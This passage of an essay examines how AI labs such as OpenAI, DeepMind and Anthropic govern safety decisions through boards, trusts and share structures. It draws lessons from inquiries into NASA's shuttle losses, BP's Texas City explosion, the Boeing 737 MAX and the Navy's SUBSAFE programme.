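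In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI abandoned the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. A nonprofit's assets legally belong to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. OpenAI needed their consent, or at least their promise not to sue, before it could complete the restructuring. Its employees could not pressure these officials by threatening to join Microsoft.

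OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, so its control no longer depends on how many shares it owns.

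The requirement that directors consider only the mission on safety and security matters came from this agreement. The attorneys general also protected the role of the Safety and Security Committee, a group of foundation directors that reviews OpenAI's safety practices. The committee can require more safeguards before a release, or halt the release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but attended the company's board only as an observer, so he had no duty to balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

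This arrangement gives the overseers a power that is easier to use than the one they had in 2023. Dismissing the chief executive put everyone's job and shares at risk at once. Delaying a model for two months costs revenue, but the chief executive keeps his position and employees have less reason to leave. A committee can also delay one model and approve the next, building a record that teaches staff what to expect.

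OpenAI's new structure also has weaknesses. When the restructuring took effect, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, with Kolter as the exception. The foundation can dismiss the company's board, but its directors are unlikely to do so while they sit on that board themselves. The attorneys general recognised this and required the foundation to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, but gave it a year to comply. The safety committee also learns about a model mainly from the company's staff, so it may lack information it needs to oversee them. And if it halted a release that the chief executive badly wanted, his supporters could still threaten to leave.

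The agreement may change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company went back to the attorneys general for easier terms. That is speculation, but OpenAI did revise its structure under investor pressure in 2025. The attorneys general would have to agree to new terms, and their successors may view the agreement differently.

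### DeepMind asks for independence

DeepMind's founders sought safeguards before they gave up ownership. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the lab in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders set the conditions that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that a board would oversee the ethics and safety of its work.

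Google's oversight board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk took part, and four months later he helped found OpenAI as a competitor to Google. Outsiders who know enough to oversee an AI lab are often people who might start, fund or advise another one. Google's promise to create the board did little to settle who should sit on it, what information members should receive or what they could stop.

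The founders then looked for a structure with more legal force. They proposed to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", a new kind of organisation that would pursue a public purpose with continued support from Google. One version had a board of nine, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent directors. If DeepMind and Google had disagreed over whether to release a system, the independent directors would have decided, because either side would have needed at least two of their votes for a majority.

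Google had little reason to accept, because it already owned and funded DeepMind. In 2019 the lab lost about £477 million, and its parent company wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. The founders could threaten to leave, but DeepMind's technology and computers would have stayed with Google. The founders had more leverage before the sale, when they could still have refused to sign. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

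Hassabis concluded from this that influence from inside a company matters more than its governance structure. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

His view has some merit. An outside board sees a system late and in summary. The head of the lab can change a research plan before anyone has written a proposal, choose who runs the safety teams and argue with the parent company's chief executive in private. The 2023 merger gave Hassabis direct authority over far more of Google's AI research than an oversight board for DeepMind would have covered. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had strong formal powers but almost no influence over the staff.

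But this safeguard depends on Hassabis, whom Google can replace and who may retire or change his mind. Nobody outside the company can tell how often he has used his influence, or whether he has ever used it to stop something profitable. In Kreps's theory of culture, a reputation has to be attached to something that outlasts any individual, but Hassabis's standing with Google's executives is personal. He also reached his conclusion after losing the negotiation, when influence from inside was the only option left.

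In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis was one of two executives who signed the post explaining the change, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. He had made a ban on military use one of his conditions when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By 2025 he either could no longer hold Google to that condition or no longer wanted to. In either case, a contract that an outside party could enforce might have kept the ban in place.

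The governance structure proposed for DeepMind was never created, so DeepMind's experience is poor evidence that such structures don't work. It does suggest that an owner rarely gives up control voluntarily after buying a company. No body could enforce the promises made in 2014, and goodwill wasn't enough to ensure they were kept.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their company the following year. Unlike DeepMind's founders, they could write the rules before anyone else owned the business. Anthropic also had no nonprofit parent, as OpenAI did. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust controls the choice of directors through a special share, while ordinary investors hold the economic value.

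The rules changed when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out the new terms. The trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but generally gives it no other vote. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. This share has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share has any economic value. The public will buy Class A shares, with one vote each.

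The trust elects four of the seven directors, and holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair. Neither issuing more Class A shares nor giving away most of their personal stock reduces the founders' 50.1%.

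The founders' percentage and the trust's power apply to different decisions. If the four trust-appointed directors wanted to replace Dario Amodei, the founders could not use their 50.1% to vote those directors out. But under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the company's charter normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block one. The trust's directors have the stronger position on whom to employ and what to release.

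| | While the founders' share exists | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of directors | Trust | Trust |
| Remaining directors | Founders, in practice | Class A stockholders |
| General stockholder votes | Founders hold 50.1% | Class A stockholders |
| Special employee votes | On limited matters | None |

The trust has only indirect control over the company's work. NDTV Profit points out that it can't dismiss the chief executive and has to rely on the directors it elected to do so. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thinks a model is unsafe must persuade the other trustees, who must then persuade or replace the directors. Those directors must in turn persuade or overrule the executives. Even OpenAI's directors, who could act directly,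 failed in 2023.

In an April 2026 announcement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Anthropic had promised such a majority by September 2027. KSL reports that Narasimhan also sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

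Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules classify Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee. The trust was meant to be a check on executives, but its control of the board has allowed one of them to help choose board candidates. The trust still has the final vote on its own directors.

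### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long suspected that others could take away the trust's powers. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In a later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the site interpreted the company's charter as making the Class T share permanent unless the trust chose to convert it. But a permanent share protects the trust only partially if others can change the trust's rules. In June 2026, Fortune still described a supermajority of investors as able to end the arrangement.

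Under the prospectus, the main counterweight shifts from outside investors to insiders. Anthropic will issue Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters and have no economic value, to employees other than the co-founders. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that employees will hold these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

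If he is right, a coalition like the one that defeated OpenAI's board will have a legal way to prevail at Anthropic. Executives and employees could vote, whereas those at OpenAI had to threaten to leave. A vote has rules, gives people time to hear both sides and doesn't require anyone to endanger the company. It might also protect Anthropic from reckless or badly informed trustees. But the trust would be weakest in the kind of dispute where it is most needed, one in which the founders and most of the staff agree and are wrong.

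How much the trust's formal authority matters would then depend on the employees' values. Those who pledged the most shares to charity would have the most votes, and they may care more about the mission than their colleagues do. They may also be the founders' most committed supporters. A pledge doesn't entirely remove the financial motive, since a higher share price means more money for their chosen causes.

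Anthropic claims that its culture is one of its strengths. The Straits Times quotes the filing's description of "a low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which capability and safety reinforce each other. The research on companies' advertised values suggests that this is little guide to what the employees would do. Anthropic also points to its decisions not to make image or video generators and to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills. The company's leaders made these decisions, and there is no public sign that the trust had to press for them.

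No public test of the trust's power is known. It has appointed directors, but it isn't known to have removed one against the founders' wishes, and its directors aren't known to have stopped a release that the executives wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether the two sides agree, whether they settle disagreements privately, or whether the trustees avoid disputes they expect to lose.

Any director who did try to slow the company down would have to consider its financial commitments as well as its staff. According to figures from *The Wall Street Journal* that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the contracts. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. That gives it more independence than OpenAI's nonprofit had in 2023, and is enough to survive a delayed release but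 not a long halt during which it still had to make those payments. The contracts therefore limit what the trustees can ask for, even though the trustees didn't sign them.

### When the founders leave

The founders' share is meant to last as long as enough of them remain involved. A co-founder can lose membership of the Founder LLC by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, the Straits Times reports. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining. According to the Straits Times' account of the draft filing, the founders' successors also count, and there is a transition period.

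Until then, control can become more concentrated as people leave. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each member has one vote, so any four of the original seven can direct the share. When only three members remain, two could direct 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, Lichtenberg explains, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. An even split among six founders would therefore leave the decision to public investors, whose influence the structure was designed to limit.

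After the founders' share ends, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Investors would then have to win elections in more than one year to take over the seats that the trust doesn't control. The trust will keep its majority because its Class T share has no expiry date. The employees' Class E shares end with the founders' share, so insiders would also lose the means by which Mowshowitz thinks they can overrule the trust. Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

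The trust's formal position will therefore be strongest after the people who created the company's culture have gone, and much will depend on who the trustees are. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the expertise they are meant to have. Lichtenberg names four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, was among the first trustees announced in 2023 but left the following year. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees could hire advisers, and people from other fields may be harder for AI executives to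 impress. But with no specialist among them, they would have to rely on Anthropic's own staff, or on the directors they chose, to tell them whether a new model was dangerous enough to stop.

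## What accident inquiries found about culture and structure

Anthropic's trust has had no public test, and OpenAI's board has had only one. Other industries have a longer and better documented record of such tests. After a spacecraft breaks up or a refinery explodes, investigators can read internal memos, question the people involved and work out who knew what. NASA, BP and Boeing had formal safeguards against the kinds of disaster they later suffered, and inquiries described in detail why those safeguards failed.

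### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. On Challenger, rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather and let hot gas escape from a joint in a booster rocket. On Columbia, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere about two weeks later.

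NASA's main safeguard was the flight readiness review, a series of meetings before each launch in which engineers and managers went through known problems and signed off on the shuttle as fit to fly. NASA held these reviews before both flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, attributed the reviews' failure to what she called the normalization of deviance. According to the summary of her account in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), people at the agency gradually redefined an anomaly as normal.

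The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces this process for both faults. The shuttle's designers had not expected gas to erode the seals or foam to hit the vehicle, so the first occurrence of each violated the design specifications. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and let flights continue while they worked on a fix. When it happened again, they treated it as something within their experience. When worse damage occurred and the shuttle still came home, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Several trouble-free flights usually followed each incident, and engineers examined each one separately, so they did not see a trend.

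In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters on another shuttle. Managers gave the incident a lower status than they had given earlier ones. The deadline they set for fixing the problem was after the next launch, and they then moved it to after Columbia's flight. At the review before the next launch, managers accepted a justification for flying that a senior manager, Linda Ham, later called "lousy" in an e-mail. They didn't discuss the incident at the review before Columbia's launch.

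A congressional committee concluded after Challenger that the reviews had worked as designed, but that nobody could expect them to stop a flight over a flaw that managers had already classed as an acceptable risk. NASA's staff followed the review rules, so this wasn't decoupling. The rules lost their force because staff had changed what counted as a problem. NASA's list of critical parts had lost its force in the same way. By 2003 it had 4,222 entries for parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

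Once NASA had classed a fault as harmless, engineers who disagreed had to prove it was dangerous. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They argued their case by telephone for two and a half hours with managers at two NASA centres, but they had no good data on how cold affected the boosters' seals. They had seen the need for tests in 1985, but the work had low priority because everyone had already accepted that the seals eroded. NASA's manager for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation.

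Columbia's engineers learned of the foam strike the day after launch and asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras. Managers refused and told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, without explaining how. The engineers couldn't prove there was damage without the pictures, so they had to rely on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, but their analysis got only three minutes when it reached the managers in charge of the mission. The investigators thought managers should have asked for proof that Columbia was unharmed, instead of requiring engineers to prove it was damaged.

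NASA also had a safety department whose staff should have asked for that proof. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up an office within weeks but didn't give its head that authority, and safety staff at the agency's centres still relied for funding on the programmes they checked. Government auditors objected to this in 1990, but NASA didn't change it. By 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme was "buying" safety services from the centres. One official in Houston both advised the programme on safety and ran headquarters' review of that safety work, so he had to give an independent opinion of his own activities. Safety staff said little in the meetings about the foam.

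NASA told the Columbia investigators at the start of their inquiry that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble. The investigators concluded that the agency did not work this way. They blamed its culture and structure as much as the foam that struck the shuttle, but their main remedy was a structural one, a separate engineering authority with sole power to grant waivers of technical requirements. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The investigators had also considered relying on better management practices to improve the culture, but decided that this approach had serious limits.

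After Challenger, NASA never built the independent safety office that the 1986 commission had asked for, and later managers undid many of the changes it did make. Investigators later described culture as a force that can outlast reorganisations and changes of personnel. The failure of NASA's partial reform fits that view, but it doesn't show whether a complete reform would also have failed without a new culture.

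### Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chair, the former US secretary of state James Baker. Its job was to examine safety culture and oversight at all five of BP's US refineries, not to find the cause of the explosion.

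The panel's central distinction is between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and faulty alarms, which can lead to fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had fallen. Its managers took the lower rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable too. But lower injury rates don't show whether a pressure valve works. A refinery's equipment can deteriorate for years without causing an explosion, and its injury rates can stay low the whole time.

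BP had safeguards that applied directly to process safety. It had internal standards for inspecting equipment, testing alarms and investigating near misses. It audited its refineries, and a committee of its board received a report every year that covered process safety. The Baker panel found weaknesses at each stage:

- Inspections and tests were overdue, and BP's system for managing safety did not ensure that refineries met the company's own standards on time.
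- Auditors concentrated on whether a refinery had the management systems that the law required, and much less on whether those systems worked. They found some of the same faults again and again.
- Staff combined the figures as they passed them up the company. By the time a report reached the head of refining and marketing, it no longer gave separate figures for each refinery.
- No senior executive was responsible for process safety in refining. Plant managers had a lot of discretion and changed jobs often, and head office sent them more safety initiatives than their staff could handle.

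BP's directors therefore thought much better of their refineries than the facts justified. Like the directors of Wells Fargo, they received regular reports that left out the figures they most needed. The panel couldn't determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, so its findings don't show that the company knowingly traded lives for profit.

The panel did hold the chief executive, John Browne, partly responsible. Browne was well known for his interest in environmental issues, and the panel said BP's refineries would probably have been safer if he had shown comparable leadership on process safety, according to a news report reproduced by the blog Latest Market Buzz (2007). The panel's members had spent a year inside the company and clearly believed that leaders matter, but they were giving an opinion about something that didn't happen.

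The panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state and a generally good one at Carson in California, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. BP owned all five refineries and they had the same corporate rules, so those rules did not determine how people at a plant treated each other. Cherry Point and Carson had both belonged to another oil company, ARCO, until BP bought it in 2000, and their older habits may have survived. However, the panel found that people at every refinery tolerated serious departures from safe practice, so employees' trust in their managers was not enough to give Cherry Point good process safety.

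BP paid for the panel, whose charter excluded assigning blame. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion itself, was blunter and attributed the disaster to failings at all levels of the corporation. As a structural remedy, it asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, because the board hadn't known which questions to ask.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

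Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the flight controls repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Kroll and colleagues attribute the design to business pressure, which they say led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work on the new software. Boeing told regulators that a similar system had performed well on one of its military tankers, but the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots.

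The formal safeguard was certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so American law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees acted for the regulator but depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. NASA's safety staff had much the same problem.

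Congress later required the FAA to appoint a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and how the company carried out this delegated work. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture. Boeing's policies encouraged employees to report problems, but many doubted that the company would protect those who did. The panel also found that Boeing had changed the reporting lines of the employees who act for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. Some of those opportunities remained because managers could still influence these employees' pay and ranking for layoffs.

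The panel examined Boeing as it was about five years after the crashes, not as it was when it designed the software. Its findings are therefore weak evidence about what caused the crashes, but better evidence of how slowly trust recovers. After two disasters and a worldwide grounding, Boeing's executives had strong reasons to mean what they said about safety, yet many of their staff still weren't convinced.

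### Hopkins's case for structure

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books about Texas City and other industrial disasters, thinks inquiries that end by blaming culture stop too early. In his view, structure creates culture. BP's safety engineers reported to the managers of business units, and those managers earned bonuses for cutting costs and raising output. An engineer who wanted to shut down a unit for repairs had to persuade someone who would lose money by agreeing and who also controlled the engineer's career. Most people in that position will learn to raise fewer objections, newcomers will learn the same from them, and investigators years later will call the result complacency.

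Hopkins's remedy is to have the engineers report to a senior engineer at headquarters who has a separate budget, and to stop basing managers' pay mainly on cost and output. People will behave differently because they are rewarded for different things, and their attitudes will follow. Directors can't order anyone to care about corrosion, but they can change a reporting line in a month, which makes this more practical than appealing to values.

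The inquiries give his argument a good deal of support. NASA's safety staff and Boeing's delegated engineers had the same conflict of interest as BP's, although the organisations had little else in common. BP's later history also fits it. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. By then, BP had had three years to act on the Baker panel's advice. That advice concerned refineries, so the blowout isn't a fair test of it, but it suggests that lessons spread slowly between business units that largely run themselves. BP's next chief executive set up a central safety division with the power to intervene in those units.

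Hopkins's argument that structure creates culture leaves open who will change the structure and keep the changes in place. BP's leaders chose the structure that put cost first, and they could have changed it at any time before the explosion. At NASA, the White House and Congress had set budgets and schedules that pushed managers towards cheaper arrangements. The structure still depends on the priorities of the people at the top, at least until someone outside their control can keep it in place.

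### SUBSAFE

The best-known example of a lasting safety structure is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. In April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed and flooded the engine room. The Navy began SUBSAFE two months later. The programme covers only what a submarine needs to keep water out and to resurface if water gets in. The Navy also limited how deep each existing submarine could dive until inspectors had recertified it.

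SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties. A programme manager is responsible for building or repairing the submarine on time and within budget. A separate technical authority sets the safety requirements, and a third organisation checks that the work meets them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which studied the programme as a model for NASA, a manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from both of the others. The programme is also fairly well protected from budget cuts. NASA, by contrast, had made the shuttle programme responsible for schedule, cost, safety requirements and waivers of those requirements.

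SUBSAFE also requires shipyards to keep records of measurements or tests for each critical weld or valve, which somebody else can check. If the records are missing, the part doesn't qualify, even if the workers who made or installed it are sure it's sound. Auditors examine both the finished submarines and the organisations that build and maintain them.

Staff receive annual training that includes the loss of the Thresher. The Navy's separate programme for nuclear reactors also teaches other organisations' accidents. Between 1996 and 2003, it gave more than 5,000 people a course on the lessons of Challenger. NASA had no similar course on its own accident, and some of its senior managers eventually attended the 143rd presentation of the Navy's course.

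Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines since. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 more by then. SUBSAFE does not account for the whole difference, because many of the 16 were early and primitive boats, and submarine design improved a great deal in the meantime.

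The one disputed case in the record is the submarine Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Nobody has established why. Kroll and colleagues count it as a SUBSAFE vessel and link its loss to the Navy's decision to cut short an overhaul so that it could return to service sooner. Sullivan said that it had never been certified and that the programme would probably not have saved it. On either account, the Navy sent a submarine to sea without doing all the safety work. If Sullivan was right, the rules held for certified submarines, but the Navy, under operational pressure, avoided them by keeping an uncertified one in service.

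SUBSAFE supports Hopkins's view more than the view that culture comes first. The Navy wrote rules after a disaster, and the rules created habits. Staff still remember the Thresher largely because the Navy requires them to hear about it every year. But the rules still depend on people being honest. In 2021, a metallurgist at a foundry that cast steel for submarine hulls pleaded guilty to falsifying test results for about three decades. Auditors had checked records throughout that time, and the records had looked fine. Prosecutors didn't allege that any hull had failed.

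The investigators also recommended that NASA learn from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and confirms in a formal letter that each is ready for launch. The launches it verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent checking probably explains some of that gap, but the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets and spent more on each one.

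### Can culture make a dangerous system safe?

In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had fewer serious accidents than the danger of their work would suggest. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power station. Karl Weick, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, developed the ideas further. These researchers called their subjects high-reliability organisations.

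They found that officers on an aircraft carrier give orders by rank when things are quiet. When aircraft are landing every minute, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. Kroll and colleagues write that such organisations also investigate small irregularities, give many people responsibility for safety while making clear who decides, and value maintenance as much as new equipment.

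The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing that two properties make some technologies dangerous whoever runs them. One is complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways operators can't foresee. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, but a tightly coupled one needs strict central procedures. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both needs, so a system with both properties would sooner or later have what he called a "normal accident".

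In Roberts and her colleagues' account, aircraft carriers switch between central control and improvisation every day. NASA couldn't do this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired how well NASA's mission controllers handled emergencies, but found that the engineers who had organised themselves to study the foam strike had no proper way to reach the people in charge.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons in the Cold War. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support high-reliability theory, but Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives, including some that safety measures had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was in fact a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At one of these,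 in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

This debate is hard to settle with evidence. A long period without accidents may result from good habits or from luck, and Perrow's supporters can always reply that a system with a good record wasn't so tightly coupled. The organisations that Roberts and her colleagues studied also had the advantage of frequent feedback. A carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and sees at once when something goes wrong. People who run a system that fails once in twenty years can't learn this way, and may learn the wrong thing, as NASA's engineers did when each safe return made them more confident.

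If Perrow is even partly right, a good culture reduces the number of accidents but can't make every system acceptable. Some systems need a simpler or slower design, and a few may not be worth operating. Dobbe applies to AI a related point from Nancy Leveson, who also served on the Baker panel. She argues that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. An AI lab with careful staff and a model that passes every test may still release something dangerous if the danger comes from how people and other software use the model.

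### Culture as something to install

An organisation that accepts that its culture is bad will want to fix it, and may treat culture as one more safety device, which Kroll and colleagues warn against. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but someone still has to take those actions, and someone more powerful has to let them stand. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but whether that makes the flight safer depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept the cost of any resulting delay.

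Some organisations appoint an official critic to argue against each decision. Experiments with teams have found that this has little effect when the other members know the critic is only playing a part. Kroll and colleagues add that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Formal rules provide most of these, so this part of their argument is closer to Hopkins's than their stress on culture might suggest.

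They also think an organisation should agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that people don't have to reargue this under pressure. Their example is the error budget, a practice at Google and other large internet companies. Managers decide beforehand how much downtime a service may have over a period. Once the service has used up that allowance, the engineers responsible for reliability can hold back new features until it recovers. Senior managers can overrule them, but the company's culture makes this embarrassing, and somebody has to write a review of what happened.

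An error budget resembles a frontier safety framework, since both set a threshold in advance and require a delay when it is crossed. But an internet company loses money whenever its service is down, so its leaders want the rule to hold. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, only an outside force such as regulation can constrain the company.

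### The problem of hindsight

Accident investigators know the outcome, which can make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. A foam strike looks like an obvious warning after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, but at the time it was one of many defects on a vehicle that came back damaged from every flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that someone playing Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded, whereas NASA's staff did not see the risk that way. The board took advice on hindsight and tried to reconstruct each decision as it had looked at the time.

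Hindsight bias usually leads people to blame whoever made the last mistake. Dobbe explains that they focus on what an operator did wrong and forget to ask what was reasonable in the circumstances. Blaming the organisation's culture avoids that error but is open to a similar one, because after an accident people easily call an organisation "complacent" and "overconfident" when they might have called it "experienced" and "decisive" had it been lucky.

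The inquiries are also less independent of the theories than they appear. According to NASA's history, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents and finds the normalization of deviance in both. Its account of how managers downgraded the foam problem is based on NASA's own documents and is convincing, but the chapter shouldn't count as separate confirmation of Vaughan's theory.

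An inquiry also begins with a failure, and nobody has counted the organisations that had the same habits but no disaster, or those that had a disaster despite having SUBSAFE's rules. Comparing cases within one organisation avoids part of this problem. In the years when NASA was flying with loose foam, it stopped launches, sometimes for months, to repair damaged wiring and cracks in some metal fittings. Its leaders, budget pressures and safety staff were the same in each case. The difference was that engineers could see at once how the wiring or the fittings might destroy a shuttle. The way people classified each fault explains much better why NASA stopped for one kind and not the other. A general verdict that its culture put schedule before safety can't explain that difference.

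### How much of this applies to AI labs

Of these cases, the shuttle is probably the closest to an advanced AI system. It was an experimental vehicle that managers treated as if it were in routine service. An AI lab that practises iterative deployment also learns from each release, and it can make NASA's mistake if it takes the absence of serious harm as proof of a margin of safety. A result that would have stopped a release two years ago may look ordinary once several models have produced it. A lab can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as a warning, and by requiring approval from someone outside the product team to change that definition.

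BP's confusion of two kinds of safety probably has a counterpart in AI labs too. A lab can record steady improvement in how often its model gives offensive answers and still learn little about whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Kroll and colleagues think the AI industry already makes this sort of mistake when it treats good scores on tests of bias or alignment as if they were safety. They also describe companies that reward releases and growth and give safety reviewers no veto. They offer these as parallels with past disasters and haven't measured how common these practices are.

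AI labs lack much of what made SUBSAFE work. The Navy knew it had to keep water out, and it could calculate the pressure at a given depth and test whether a weld would withstand it. AI researchers have no complete list of the dangerous things a new model might do, and no test that can show a model will never do them. A lab could still require documentary proof, but the documents would prove only that somebody had run certain tests.

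Submarines also change slowly. The Navy can keep a requirement for decades and record the reason for it, and the head of its reactor programme serves for at least eight years. AI labs replace their models within months, so a requirement may be out of date before anyone has learned to audit it. Kroll and colleagues would resist too much emphasis on such differences, because they argue that treating AI as wholly new has given the industry an excuse to ignore what other fields know. But they write about the harms of systems already in use, and they reject speculation about catastrophe from future systems, which is the risk that the labs' unusual structures exist to control.

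The lack of a strong regulator may matter less than it seems. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX, and eventually did, but it had relied on Boeing's staff to tell it what the software could do. NASA had no outside regulator for the shuttle. In both cases, the people who checked safety depended on the people they were checking. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than NASA's safety staff had, but it also relies on the people it checks.

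A lab could copy the Navy's division of authority without a regulator or a full list of hazards. It could move the power to grant exceptions to its safety framework from the executives responsible for releases to an engineer whose budget and bonus don't depend on the release date. But the chief executive could take that power back if it became inconvenient, unless the company's charter or an agreement with someone outside the company prevented it.

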